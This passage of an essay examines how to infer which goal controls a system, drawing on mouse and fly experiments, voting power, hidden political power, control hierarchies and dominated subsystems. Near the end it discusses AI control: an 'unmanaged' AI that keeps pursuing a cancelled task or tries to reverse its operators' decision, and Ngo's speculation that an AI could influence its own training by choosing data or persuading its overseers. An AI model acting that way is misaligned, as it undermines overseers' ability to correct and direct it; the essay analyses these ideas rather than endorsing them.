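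This comparison isn't conclusive. Richman and colleagues estimated each need from how much the mouse went on to eat or drink before it stopped, and a mouse's last choice may contain information about its needs that this estimate misses. Changing a need directly gives better evidence, because it comes close to turning a heater's dial. The researchers did this by using light to activate thirst-producing neurons, for 10 seconds at a time, in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Some of the 69 stimulations led the mouse to switch from food to water, while others had no visible effect. The preference for water also outlasted the light by at least 10 seconds. Thirst therefore governed the mice's choices only by changing how likely they were to choose water.

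Richman and colleagues explain all this with a model roughly like a marble on a shaking tray. The marble's position represents the state of the mouse's brain, and each need makes a hollow in the tray, which is deeper when the need is stronger. The marble usually stays in the hollow it is in, but now and then a shake carries it into the other one. Drinking makes the water hollow shallower, so the marble is less likely to stay there. In simulations with three parameters fitted to the mice's choices, bouts were about the right length and artificial thirst worked only some of the time.

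Recordings from seven mice also supported the model. In the second before the odour arrived, about 20% of the neurons recorded in a session carried information about the next choice. This signal became less reliable just before a switch, as expected if the marble is near the edge of a hollow. On this account, Buridan's donkey can choose because it is already in a food-seeking or water-seeking state before anyone offers it a choice.

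Fruit flies also alternate between competing goals, usually switching within seconds. Ladd and Simpson (2025), in *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila*, put male flies in wells about 16 millimetres across and scored the first five minutes of video, with 10 flies in each test. They prompted grooming by covering flies in dust, feeding by starving them first, and courting by adding a virgin female. Most flies that were only dusted spent 60–80% of the time grooming, and most that were only starved spent 20–80% of it feeding. Flies that were both dusted and starved alternated, and most spent 40–70% of their time grooming and 5–45% feeding.

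Competition also shortened feeding bouts, which averaged 13.6 seconds when food was the only attraction, 10.4 seconds when there was also a female, and 3.55 seconds when there was dust as well. Ladd and Simpson suggest that flies alternate because each action reduces the drive behind it, though they accept that the drives may instead fade at different rates. The flies' behaviour also seems compatible with the kind of random switching Richman and colleagues found in mice, so these results don't show which rule the flies followed.

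### Priorities that depend on the situation

In 1943, the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that human needs have an order of priority, with physical needs first and self-fulfilment last. Ladd and Simpson asked whether flies have an absolute order of priority. Their dust-covered flies typically groomed first, then fed, then courted, but flies that were hungry enough ate while still dusty, and some dusty males courted. Ladd and Simpson call this a soft hierarchy. Flies may groom first partly because the dust is already on them, while the food and the female are a short walk away. Ladd and Simpson think this matters less than the strength of the drives, because the wells holding the flies are so small.

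When male flies were dusty and starved and had a female present, only 60% fed, and none sang to her with their wings, the behaviour that Ladd and Simpson used to identify the start of courtship. Dusty males did court when there was no food around, but someone who had seen only the test with food might reasonably have concluded that courtship always comes last. The order also differed between strains of the same species. In a comparison with a sample size of 20, flies of a second laboratory strain groomed more and fed less than flies of the first, and their grooming bouts were about twice as long.

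Hunger seems a good candidate for a dominant goal in mice, since an animal that doesn't eat will die. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) tested hunger against social contact in 20-minute trials. They compared well-fed male mice with the same mice after 18 or 48 hours without food. In two further conditions, they kept the mice well fed but used light to activate neurons that drive eating, either throughout the trial or only for the 20 minutes before it. Each condition had 16 mice.

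Hungrier male mice spent less time mating when the cage held both food and a receptive female. Without food, males spent about the same amount of time mating however hungry they were. Aggression towards a male intruder followed a similar pattern. This suggests that hunger competes with sex and fighting when food is available, rather than suppressing them in general. An investigator who tested hungry mice only without food would find that hunger had little effect on how they treated other mice, and might wrongly conclude that it could never compete with their social goals.

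The competition also worked in the other direction. Males ate less when there was a female in the cage, in every hunger condition, while a male intruder made little difference to how much they ate. Burnett and colleagues point out that fighting took much less time than pursuing and mating with a female, so the residents may have had enough time left to eat. In a much shorter trial, a male intruder might have reduced their eating too, so the results don't necessarily mean that sex ranks above food and food ranks above defending territory.

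Location mattered even more. Burnett and colleagues also starved the intruders, which were smaller and younger than the residents. The hungry intruders soon started eating in their own cages. But in a dominant male's cage, the same hunger that kept residents from mating was not enough to make most of them eat even 0.1 grams within 20 minutes. Only a few ate that much when the owner was away, and only one did when he was present. Each group had 12 to 16 mice, and some of the mice had gone 48 hours without food.

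None of these researchers found a goal that wins every conflict in all circumstances. It still makes sense to say that one goal dominates another under particular conditions, as long as the claim includes what else the animal could have done and how long it was observed. The length of observation matters a great deal for the hungry and thirsty mice. If each choice has a 6% chance of being a switch, a mouse that has just chosen food has a better than even chance of choosing food the next ten times. An observer who left at that point would probably conclude that hunger controlled the mouse's behavior, while one who stayed for the whole session would also see the mouse drink.

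The animal may also have no part that ranks its goals. Ladd and Simpson looked for neurons that affected all three of the choices their flies made, which might have pointed to a decision centre, but found none. They tested only a few groups of neurons, so such a centre may still exist. But an orderly result doesn't require one, since the room settles at 26.5 degrees without any part that compares 30 with 20.

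## What persistence under pressure shows about control

The mice and flies in these experiments switched goals as their needs and surroundings changed. Someone who still suspects that one goal controls the animal's behavior might make its conditions harder and see which goal it keeps pursuing.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has two goals, to clean the living room and to keep its battery above 20%. As the battery runs low, its owner pours flour on the carpet. The robot leaves the flour and heads for its charger. She pours out more flour, and it still leaves. She puts chairs in the way, and it steers around them. She concludes that the goal of staying charged governs the robot.

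Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Find a situation in which two goals call for different behaviour.
2. Raise the cost of pursuing each goal, or the opposition to it, in comparable steps.
3. Record the point at which the system gives up each goal.
4. Conclude that the goal it kept longest governs the system.

The first three steps measure persistence, but the fourth is a claim about what governs the robot. That depends on what the robot would do if its goals were different, and she hasn't changed any of them.

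### What an animal will pay

The best argument for inferring control from persistence starts from how hard it is to persist without correcting errors. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity, the ability to find a path from different starting points, as the two marks of goal-directed behaviour. A dung beetle shows both when it moves a ball of dung away from the pile and from other beetles that might steal it. It holds its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. A fixed sequence of steps would fail at the first obstacle, so something must be correcting the beetle's errors.

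But persistence can disappear while the goal remains. The beetles steer by polarised light from the sky. When researchers fitted them with shields that blocked their view upwards, they could no longer find their way from the pile, though they presumably still had as much reason to leave. The standard is also broad, since Babcock and McShea count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed.

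Comparing two goals requires a common unit for the effort or hardship a system will accept to reach them. In the 1920s, psychologists at Columbia University built an *obstruction box*, in which a rat had to cross an electrified grid to reach food, water or a mate. They counted its crossings in a fixed time and took more crossings to mean a stronger drive. Animal welfare researchers later borrowed the idea of *consumer demand* from economics. They make an animal work for something, for example by pecking a key, then increase the work required and measure how much less the animal takes.

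Suppose a hen must peck 10 times for each portion of food and 10 times for each visit to a dust bath. She takes 50 portions and 20 baths a day. When both requirements rise to 40 pecks, she takes 45 portions and 5 baths. She now pecks 1,800 times a day for food instead of 500, but still 200 times for baths. This is good evidence that she would give up dust baths before food, which is useful to a farmer deciding what to put in her cage.

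How much the hen would put up with to reach the dust bath is weaker evidence about what governs her day than about how strongly she wants to bathe. When the bath was easier to reach, she made 20 trips to it, and a hen with no interest in bathing would have made none. How much she would put up with also depends on her circumstances, as it did for the hungry mice that wouldn't eat in a dominant male's cage. And persistence measures only the strength of a desire. An unwilling addict may put up with more to get a drug than to get anything else, while wishing not to want it.

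### Getting one's way by luck

Pressure tests often measure whether a party got what it wanted, because outcomes are easier to observe than effort, but outcomes can also depend on luck.

A committee has three members with 5, 3 and 1 votes, and it needs a majority of the nine votes to pass anything. If all eight possible combinations of yes and no votes are equally likely, the smallest member gets its way half the time. It might also persist in its goal despite every bribe and threat. Yet neither it nor the member with three votes ever affects a decision, because the member with five votes decides everything alone.

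The political theorist Brian Barry separated success of this kind from power. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* is how much trying increases that probability. In voting, decisiveness is the probability that a voter gets the result it voted for and would have changed that result by voting the other way. If $S$ is a voter's probability of success and $D$ its decisiveness, then in a committee like this one

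$$S = D + \frac{1-D}{2} = \frac{1+D}{2}$$

A decisive voter always gets the result it voted for. When a voter isn't decisive, the others settle the outcome, and its vote matches that outcome half the time. The smallest member has $D = 0$ and $S = 1/2$, while the largest has $D = 1$ and $S = 1$.

This equation can't reliably be used in reverse to work out a party's influence from how often it wins. Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, prove that it holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. Real voters have allies, so some combinations are more likely than others. If the smallest member agrees with the largest nine times out of ten, it gets its way 90% of the time. The equation would then give it a decisiveness of 0.8, when the true figure is still zero. The only relation that holds in general is that success equals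 decisiveness plus luck, where luck means success without being decisive.

A defender of pressure tests can reply that more pressure would expose the luck. If the largest member turns against the smallest, the smallest starts to lose. Barry similarly holds that an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

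This reply works for only one kind of pressure. Making the smallest member travel six hours to every meeting makes voting harder and shows how much that member cares, but we see how much power it has when the others are made to vote against it. The fourth step of the inference treats these two kinds of pressure as interchangeable.

Even a party's record against opposition can mislead if the party always defends the same side. Suppose the committee now requires unanimity, with all combinations of votes still equally likely. A member who votes for a proposal gets it passed only a quarter of the time, because both other members have to agree, while a member who votes against it always succeeds. The member's decisiveness is a quarter in both cases. An observer who had only seen a member block proposals would record a goal that survives every attempt to defeat it, and might expect the member to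 be just as successful when it wanted something new.

### Conflicts that never come to a vote

The committee holds votes, which make some of its conflicts visible. American social scientists argued for much of the 1960s and 1970s about how to tell who has power when the most important conflicts may never come into the open.

The sociologist Floyd Hunter had argued that a small elite ruled Atlanta, and the sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued the same of the United States. In a history of the argument, the sociologist Domhoff quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's complaint that neither man had seriously tried to test this on specific cases. Dahl ran such a test in New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results in 1961. He recorded whose proposals succeeded and who blocked other people's proposals in decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. The influential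 people were mostly different in each area, so he rejected the idea of a single ruling elite.

Dahl's method is a careful version of the persistence inference. He attributes power to those who get their way against open opposition in several real conflicts.

In 1962, two other political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, objected that power also works by keeping conflicts from starting. They called this *nondecision-making*, the practice of limiting public decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. Suppose no councillor in a factory town ever proposes a tax on smoke, because they all expect that the owner would respond by closing the factory and leaving. The council's records would contain no vote on smoke, and the owner would have had no proposal to resist or defeat, so a researcher using Dahl's method would have no reason to mention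 him.

Claims of hidden control are hard to test. Dahl warned that a theory of hidden rule can survive any evidence, because if the visible leaders don't form an elite, its supporters can always suggest a hidden group behind them, and then another behind that. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to distinguish covert control of the agenda from a general bias in how the community works, and for offering little help with empirical research.

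The factory town shows how a researcher might tell these apart. Suppose the owner installs cleaner furnaces and no longer minds a tax on smoke. If councillors soon propose one, his earlier wishes were probably keeping it off the agenda. If the council stays silent because nobody has ever considered air its responsibility, his wishes made no difference. A researcher could learn this without evidence of a secret meeting, but only if the new furnaces changed nothing else in the town's politics.

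Steven Lukes went further in a 1974 book, arguing that the powerful may have no opposition to suppress if they can shape what other people want. Lukes and Haglund give the example of the campaign to repeal the American estate tax. Republicans often presented repeal as a way to help small farmers, though farms were only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed and the main beneficiaries were very rich.

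Persisting with a choice at a loss shows a strong attachment only if the chooser knows what is being lost. The hen learns how much effort food takes by pecking for it, but a farmer who votes year after year to repeal a tax, at some financial loss to himself, may have false beliefs about who pays it. Someone would have to correct those beliefs and see whether his vote changes. If it doesn't, he may care about something other than money. Lukes and Haglund are rather quick to assume that people who vote against their economic interests have been misled.

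Others think that people who talk of hidden power often mistake luck for control. The political scientist Keith Dowding, whose work Lukes and Haglund criticise, argues that some groups are *systematically lucky*, meaning that society's structure gives them what they want without their having to act. For instance, elected governments won't move to a socialist economy because the short-term costs would lose them the next election, and this suits the owners of capital. He also warns that one group's powerlessness doesn't prove another group is holding it down, since people can fail to organise without anyone trying to stop them.

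Dowding separates luck from power by looking at how people respond when someone challenges their interests. If the owners of capital are merely lucky, they will have no response. Lukes and Haglund answer that owners constrain governments without responding, just by carrying on business as usual, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how owners invest. They also argue that this arrangement is not a fixed feature of capitalism. Income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia differ from those elsewhere, which they take as evidence that political choices determine how much power owners have.

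Both sides could be right about what owners do and still disagree about power, because Dowding asks how owners would react to a challenge, while Lukes and Haglund point to the effects of what owners do anyway. It would be more useful to know whether policy would change if owners wanted something else. Suppose they came to prefer higher public spending and invested accordingly. If governments then spent more, the owners' goals would determine policy to that extent, even if no owner had ever lobbied a minister. If governments carried on as before because voters liked existing policy, the owners had just been lucky that policy suited them. Nobody can run this experiment on an economy, and comparisons between countries are a poor substitute because Scandinavia differs from the United States in much more than what its business owners want.

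### Goals held in reserve

A councillor who drops a proposal for fear of the factory's owner is responding to something the owner hasn't done. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) describes a similar arrangement inside a single person. People mostly act out of friendship, politeness or habit, although economists tend to explain their behaviour by self-interest. They return a phone call even when they have nothing useful to say, because ignoring it would be rude. Pettit suggests that self-interest is usually on standby. When a course of action threatens to seriously harm someone's interests, "alarm bells" ring, and the person starts to think about their own advantage and usually acts on it. An unfamiliar situation, a bad experience or the sight of other people doing better can set off the alarm.

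Pettit compares self-interest to two rows of posts with a ball rolling in a straight line between them. The posts explain why the ball would return to its path if something knocked it sideways, but not why it started rolling straight or why it continues, since it doesn't touch them. He argues that self-interest can likewise explain why a pattern of behaviour is *resilient*, even if it had no part in producing the behaviour on any particular day.

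An investigator seems to need pressure here, because nothing else would reveal the standby goal, but it is hard to know what to conclude from it. A woman might lend money to friends without much thought, but consider her own finances when they ask for more than $100. If she became more anxious about money and lowered this limit to $80, her answer to a request for $90 might change, but her answer to a request for $20 would not. If she stopped caring about her friends, she would refuse the $20 too. An investigator who tested her only with requests for $5,000 would conclude that she is governed by self-interest, and would make poor predictions about nearly all her loans.

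Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, doubts that self-interest is usually so inactive. Someone who decides not to cheat may both fear disapproval and think cheating is wrong, and neither motive has to be enough on its own. Pettit suggests that economic interests explain why American slave-holding was so resilient, even though slave-holders described their duties in more or less religious terms. Hindriks points out that slaves were a source of cheap labour and that people bought them on a market, where self-interest was in control from the start.

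He also objects that Pettit doesn't explain when self-interest will preserve a pattern and when it will break it. One of Pettit's examples is a golfer who thinks about leaving her club when the fees go up, then stays because she remembers that it is a good place to maintain professional contacts. Without those contacts, the same alarm bells might have led her to resign, whereas the posts in the analogy can only push the ball back towards its path.

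The golfer's behaviour when fees rise fits both accounts of her motives. The contacts may have started to matter when the fees went up, or they may have mattered all along. It would help to see whether she stays if she retires and no longer needs the contacts, with fees still at the old price. If she leaves, the contacts were probably helping to keep her there in ordinary times, as Hindriks suspects. If she stays, that fits Pettit's account, at least for golf at the old price.

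### Savers, commuters and climbers

Some goals persist because they are useful for almost any other goal. A woman saves $500 a month and keeps doing so after a pay cut, giving up first her holidays and then her car. She may want the money only to buy a house, retire early and cover any illness, even though saving seems to matter more to her than holidays or a car. If she no longer wanted a house, she would still have two reasons to save, and the same is true if she dropped either of the other goals instead.

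The goal of saving money does govern what she does on payday, but it would be a mistake to think that money is what she ultimately wants. To check, someone would have to give her the house, the pension and the medical care, and see whether she kept saving. The robot's battery presents the same problem. A robot built to mow lawns would protect its charge just as persistently, so the robot's persistence in reaching the charger gives almost no information about the job it is charging for.

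Habits can persist without serving any goal the person still has. A man whose office moved last month may keep turning left towards the old one, losing ten minutes each time. Pettit quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that if a habit ceased to serve a person's desires, conscious reasoning would override it at once. If this were always true, a lasting habit would be good evidence of a current desire. The example of the driver suggests that the override can take a while, particularly when the person isn't paying attention.

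Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to test whether a rat is acting out of habit. They train the rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. They then let it press the lever but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new from the result. If it presses as often as before, it is probably acting out of habit. Making the lever stiffer would be less informative, since a rat could give up on a stiff lever whether it was pressing out of hunger or habit.

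A goal can also govern a system by leading it to give something up. A climber who wants above all to get home alive turns back 100 metres below the summit when a storm comes in, while one who cares more about the summit keeps going. Turning back shows her priorities as clearly as continuing would. Her goal of reaching the summit still governed her climb until the storm, just as the parents' goal of visiting the museum governed where the car went until they found the door locked.

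One could defend the persistence inference by saying that the climber's goal of survival did persist, and that the observer was looking at the wrong goal. This defense is fair only if the observer named survival as the goal before the storm, because afterwards some goal can be found to fit any retreat.

Pressure can remove the goal that the investigator meant to test. Tugby describes a cat crouching at a mousehole to catch a mouse. Just as the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers it salmon, and the cat forgets about the mouse. In another case, someone wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock. One possible fix is to ask what the cat would do if it kept the relevant desires long enough to catch the mouse. This rules out the salmon, but it doesn't solve other cases that Tugby describes. A bird of prey that always misjudges its strike will repeatedly wound its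 prey, so someone judging by that pattern would think it was trying to wound. If shadows are spoiling its aim, moving it to open ground would reveal what it is trying to do without adding pressure.

### Changing the goal and leaving the pressure alone

Babcock and McShea say that A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. They take this definition, which does not involve pressure, from Dennett, who attributes it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. When someone throws a pair of dice, the movement of their hand determines how the dice land. But a thrower who wants a twelve gets the same spread of results as one who wants a two, so the thrower does not control the numbers.

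As it stands, the definition covers too much for present purposes, since it would make the weather a controller of any heater that responds to it. Restricting A to goals gives a better test than the one the robot's owner used:

1. Fix the costs, the opposition and the available alternatives.
2. Change one goal and leave the others alone.
3. See whether behaviour changes in the way the new goal calls for.
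4. Repeat at other levels of pressure.

The last step matters because a goal can have a large effect in some conditions and none in others. The saturated heater was one example, and the robot is another. Suppose its owner can raise or lower the battery limit from 20%, or tell it to clean the kitchen instead of the living room. She tests each change separately at three starting levels of charge.

| Charge | Raise limit to 30% | Lower limit to 10% | Switch to kitchen |
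|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No change | No change | Cleans the kitchen |
| 25% | Goes to charger | No change | Cleans the kitchen |
| 15% | No change | Goes back to cleaning | No change |

She tested the robot with flour and chairs only when its battery was low, and she was right that the battery limit controlled it then. But pouring more flour on the carpet would not have shown her that, for most of an ordinary morning, the choice of room determines where the robot goes and small changes to the limit have no effect.

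The new test also distinguishes cases in which the behaviour looks identical. Babcock and McShea describe two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a strong current and the other trying to get away from some noisy children. If both decide to come back, the swimmer avoiding the children turns round, while the one in the current continues to drift out.

People and animals have no settings like the robot's, so researchers have to use rough equivalents, such as feeding a rat or waiting for a golfer to retire. Researchers testing language models are tempted, like the robot's owner, to raise the stakes in a scenario rather than replace a goal, because raising the stakes is easier.

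Even a clear result can be incomplete. At 15% charge, the battery limit governs the robot's movements, but the manufacturer chose that limit so that the robot could always clean again the next day.

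## Telling a controller from a subsystem it dominates

If the vacuum cleaner's manufacturer can still change the battery limit with a software update, the robot works within a bound that someone else maintains. If the manufacturer went out of business years ago, the robot would behave the same way on an ordinary day, but it would be following a limit that someone once chose and nobody now maintains.

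A *dominated subsystem* is a part that has its own goal, but another part sets and limits its target, scope or power. Only the robot with a working manufacturer fits this definition. To tell the two robots apart, an investigator has to know how one controller can act on another.

### The dial and the boost button

William Powers thought of the nervous system as a stack of controllers, in which each level provides the set-point for the level below and receives perceptual signals from it (Nickols, 2016, *Levels of HPCT*). Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* gives an example in which the goal of staying hydrated leads to the goal of drinking a glass of water, then to bringing the glass to the lips, and then to keeping the hand steady. Similarly, a sensor in a building can raise the thermostat's set-point when someone is in the room and lower it when the room is empty.

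A higher controller can also override a lower one. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot whose lowest control layer keeps it from touching anything. With that layer alone, the robot finds an empty space and stays there until something approaches, so two people can herd it through a doorway. A second layer makes it wander, changing direction about every ten seconds, and a third makes it look for distant places that seem reachable and head for them. Higher layers take over by blocking signals inside the lower ones for a set time or by replacing those signals. The lower layers keep running without detecting the interference. Brooks called this design a *subsumption architecture*.

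Suppose a thermostat is set to 18 degrees and a woman wants the room at 22. She could turn the dial to 22, or she could press a boost button that runs the heater at a fixed output for two hours regardless of the thermostat. In today's weather, that output happens to keep the room at 22, so the two arrangements can look the same until something changes.

| What happens | Dial turned to 22 | Boost button pressed |
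|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a window | The heater works harder and the room stays near 22 | The heater's output stays the same and the room cools |
| Someone checks the thermostat's signal | It calls for heat | It calls for no heat, although the heater is running |
| Two hours pass | The room stays at 22 | The room cools to 18 |

A boost function with its own temperature sensor would resist the open window too, so an observer shouldn't rely on the window alone.

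Brooks's robot uses both methods. When the third layer picks a destination, it overrides one lower part by blocking the wandering, and it sets a target for another by sending its heading to a part of the second layer that steers around obstacles. In a simulation, the robot stopped wandering while it followed two corridors, still avoided an obstacle on the way, and started wandering again afterward.

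The higher layer doesn't always determine where the robot goes, either. Faulty sonar readings sometimes led the real robot to choose a destination behind a wall. It drove towards the wall until the pull of the destination and the push of the obstacle nearly cancelled out, then stopped. Another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another destination.

### Delegation, force and domination

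Turning the dial is an example of what tsvibt calls *transmission*, which means controlling one thing by controlling how another acts on it. A general controls privates this way by giving orders to their commander. Someone who only makes a program run faster doesn't transmit control through it, because the program still does the same things. tsvibt admits that this isn't quite right, since people may find new uses for a faster program.

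Transmission often involves *delegation*, in which one part controls an outcome by giving another a target to pursue or a criterion to apply. An employer who tells a recruiter to interview only people with a driving licence has delegated a criterion. One who tells the recruiter to fill the post by June has delegated a goal, which tsvibt treats as a special kind of criterion. If no licensed driver applies, a recruiter with only the licence rule has nothing to do, but one with the June deadline has a reason to advertise elsewhere.

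tsvibt uses *amplitude* for the force that something exerts, even if this barely changes the outcome. The air conditioner running against a furnace, described earlier, has some amplitude despite its small effect on the temperature.

*Superiority* is a broader comparison. Roughly, one element is superior to another if it exerts more force, controls more kinds of things through longer chains of other elements, and is better at finding new means when the old ones fail. The role of force is unclear, because tsvibt includes it in the definition, as amplitude, and then adds a note that it isn't on the list.

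*Domination* means controlling something so as to stay superior to it. A king who fears one of his generals might forbid him to deal with foreign courts, threaten to punish him for recruiting more soldiers, or move his best regiments elsewhere. These measures make the general more predictable and less of a threat. According to tsvibt, something that stops when a result is good enough is easier to dominate than something that always tries to do better.

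tsvibt uses the term *cybernetic control* for cases where a mostly superior element delegates a criterion to another. His examples include setting a thermostat, giving orders, and subsidising and regulating an industry. Asking a favour of a free person doesn't count, partly because they can refuse.

A controller is superior to its subsystem in most respects but not all, because there would be no point in delegating to something that was worse at everything. A woman's body gives off roughly 100 watts of heat and her heater can give out 1,500, which is why she bought it. But the heater can do little except warm the room, while she can turn it down, unplug it or go to bed. If she tried to cool the room by fanning herself with a newspaper, she would have far less effect on the temperature than the heater, but she would still be the one in control of it.

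### Four tests

These definitions suggest four tests for whether one part dominates another:

1. Change the suspected controller's target and see whether the subsystem's target follows.
2. Change the subsystem's target and see whether the suspected controller corrects it.
3. Cut the link between them.
4. Find out which part can alter, limit or replace the other.

Suppose the woman's heater warms water for a radiator. A small controller in the heater keeps the water at a target temperature, and the thermostat adjusts this target until the room matches the dial. The dial is set to 21 degrees and the water is at 51.

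For the first test, the investigator gives the woman a thick jumper that makes her comfortable at 18. If she turns the dial down to 18, and the water target then falls to 42, both lower targets have followed hers. The test works best at an unusual time. If she comes home at six every evening and a timer also turns the heating up then, the thermostat will seem to be following her even if it is following the timer.

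Following isn't enough to show control, because imitation produces it too. A boy may go to bed whenever his older brother does, although the brother doesn't care when he sleeps. The second test shows that this isn't control, since the brother would do nothing if the boy stayed up. By contrast, suppose the woman has taken off her jumper and set the dial back to 21. If the investigator secretly turns it to 25, she turns it down again, whereas moving the dial doesn't change what she wants. Similarly, if someone raises the water target to 70, the thermostat lowers it again as the room warms.

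A missing correction is harder to interpret. The woman may be out, or she may tolerate anything up to 26. If she tolerates it, she has something like the standby control Pettit described, and only a larger change would reveal it. Corrections may also be slow, because each extra level of control can add noise and delay, as Principia Cybernetica Web points out.

The third test shows what each part does without the other. If the woman goes away for a week, the thermostat keeps the room at 21, but nobody turns it down for the empty house. If someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater, the water stays at 51 while the room warms and cools with the weather, so the heater was controlling the water and the thermostat was controlling the room. In Brooks's robot, by contrast, if a higher layer were cut off, the lower layers would go back to what they were doing before.

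Removing a part to test whether it is the controller can also be misleading. Taking out the fuse stops the thermostat from controlling the room's temperature, but the fuse doesn't set the thermostat's target.

The woman clearly passes the fourth test. She can turn the dial, buy a smaller heater or replace the whole system, and the machines can't do anything comparable to her. But this test may also reveal somebody the others missed. Suppose her landlord has fitted a lock that keeps the dial from going above 23. While she wants 21, his preferences have no visible effect on the temperature, yet he limits what she can do and could change that limit.

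The second test would also distinguish the two vacuum cleaners. If an owner finds a way to lower the battery limit to 10%, a manufacturer that maintains its robots may restore it to 20% in the next update, but if the manufacturer has closed, the limit stays at 10%.

### What a part is for

Even when we know that one part dominates another, we can misjudge what the subordinate part is for. Some heating systems run their pump for a few minutes at a time in summer to keep it from seizing up, so that there is heat in winter. The pump's controller doesn't need to represent winter, and an engineer who looked only at the controller might think it was wasting electricity.

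Software poses the same problem. Suppose a subroutine turns on a light every time it saves a file. It is doing its job badly if the program as a whole is meant to save power, but well if another part of the program needs the light. Or a part that checks for waste may have detected the extra step and allowed it because it uses so few resources. The subroutine's code could be identical in all three cases, so what looks like its preference for light may be the whole program's preference, or no preference at all.

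To find out, an investigator has to look at the code that calls the subroutine and what that code does with the result. If a loop keeps calling the subroutine until the file is saved, that is good evidence that saving the file is its job. This still assumes, for example, that a variable labelled "goal" actually works as one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can fit more than one goal, and the same may be true of a program's structure.

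### Managed parts, nested agents and coalitions

A system's parts may be able to plan, which makes them harder to dominate. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, have proposed several ways to think about this.

One approach is to distinguish *managed* from *unmanaged* agency. Suppose a company tells an AI program to book a conference venue, then decides to hold the conference online. A managed program stops looking for venues. An unmanaged program might keep negotiating, or even try to get the decision reversed. The company could manage the program by restricting its access, monitoring it and keeping an off switch. Alternatively, the company could choose a program whose own values make it cooperative, and allow it more freedom.

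Supporters of this distinction think close management makes subordinates much weaker, because measures that prevent a few dangerous actions also prevent many useful ones. They worry that unmanaged AI systems will therefore outcompete managed ones. This seems plausible, but the evidence is mostly general observation of people and teams. Others doubt that human goals resemble managed agents. They think a person has one planning system that works on different goals in turn, so a wish for coffee can compete with a wish to save money without either scheming.

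In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit discusses agents made of other agents, such as a company and its departments. He calls the whole a *superagent* and its members *subagents*, as long as it is useful to explain both levels in terms of beliefs and goals. He wants a mathematical theory that does for such systems what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. It should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so he would reject a theory in which voters are agents but the result of their vote is only a contract. It should also describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency while its members lose it.

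Kulveit doesn't know of a theory that does all this, and he has no satisfactory account of when a group becomes a superagent. He also separates an agent's place in the hierarchy from its power. "Higher" here means containing other agents, while in Powers's hierarchy it means setting the targets of lower systems. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent, but not a very strong one, and presumably its members can ignore it. He thinks people's minds vary in this way too. Some people suppress many of their own desires in a kind of internal dictatorship, whereas he tries to get his desires to cooperate.

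One commenter asked whether the key question for AI safety is still what the agents at the top want. If "top" means the superagent as a whole, the answer may be no, because a weak superagent's goals may have little effect on what its members do.

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* describes systems in which no part has to be in charge. An agent's goals act like subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. Another goal is to make these goals more systematic, and how they change depends partly on their bargaining with it. Outside incentives affect the goals' bargaining positions but don't dominate the agent. A weak goal may keep its influence by securing it early, which is similar to how Ngo thinks his childhood goals still affect him.

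Ngo accepts that all of this is speculative. Goals can bargain only if they are aware of their situation, and people still dispute whether even whole AI systems are. Training may also change an AI's goals whether or not the AI agrees. Ngo replies that an AI could influence its training, for example by selecting the data or persuading the people in charge. Nobody enforces agreements between an agent's goals, but he suggests that an agent might keep its past self's promises because it wants its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

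If Ngo is right, the four tests should find no dominated part in such an agent. Changing one goal would change the agent's behaviour without setting targets for the other goals, and no goal could replace all the others. But the heater and the cooler would produce the same test results, even though there is no agreement between them. Better evidence of a coalition would be a goal that gives way when it could have prevailed and is later favoured in return.

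### Mutual control and dependence

Control can run in both directions. Suppose Anna and Ben run cafés on the same street. Anna would charge £3 for a coffee if she had no competition, and Ben would charge £4. Anna sets her price 80% of the way from her preferred price to Ben's actual price. Ben moves only 25% of the way towards hers. If their preferred prices are $a$ and $b$, their actual prices $x$ and $y$ are

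$$x = 0.2a + 0.8y, \qquad y = 0.75b + 0.25x$$

Solving these gives

$$x = 0.25a + 0.75b, \qquad y = 0.0625a + 0.9375b$$

Anna charges £3.75 and Ben charges about £3.94. If Ben's preferred price rises by £1, Anna charges 75p more, but if Anna's preferred price rises by £1, Ben charges only about 6p more. Each passes the first test as a controller of the other, though Ben has twelve times as much influence. He still doesn't dominate Anna, because he does nothing to keep her following his prices.

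Dependence is also easy to mistake for control. A blind man relies on his guide dog to get to the shops. He chooses the shop and corrects the dog if it heads somewhere else. If someone takes the dog away, he may be stuck at home, but his choice of shop hasn't changed. He has lost a means of getting there, which doesn't show that the dog was in charge. The dog does control something, since trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to walk into traffic.

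A subordinate can also use a superior's dependence to gain control. Suppose only one accountant understands a company's books. If he starts to want Fridays off and the director closes the office on Fridays to keep him, his goals govern part of what she does, even though she can still give him orders. The difficulty here seems to be separating superiority and domination from the use of threats, which tsvibt says he hasn't fully done.

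### Hairworms and crickets

The subordinate may even live inside the animal it seems to control. Hairworms grow inside crickets and other land arthropods but mate in water. Infected crickets tend to enter water, where the adult worms come out and the crickets risk drowning. Hosts and parasites often have conflicting interests in the host's behaviour (Poulin, 2013), and natural selection has often favoured parasites that change that behaviour in ways that help them reproduce or spread.

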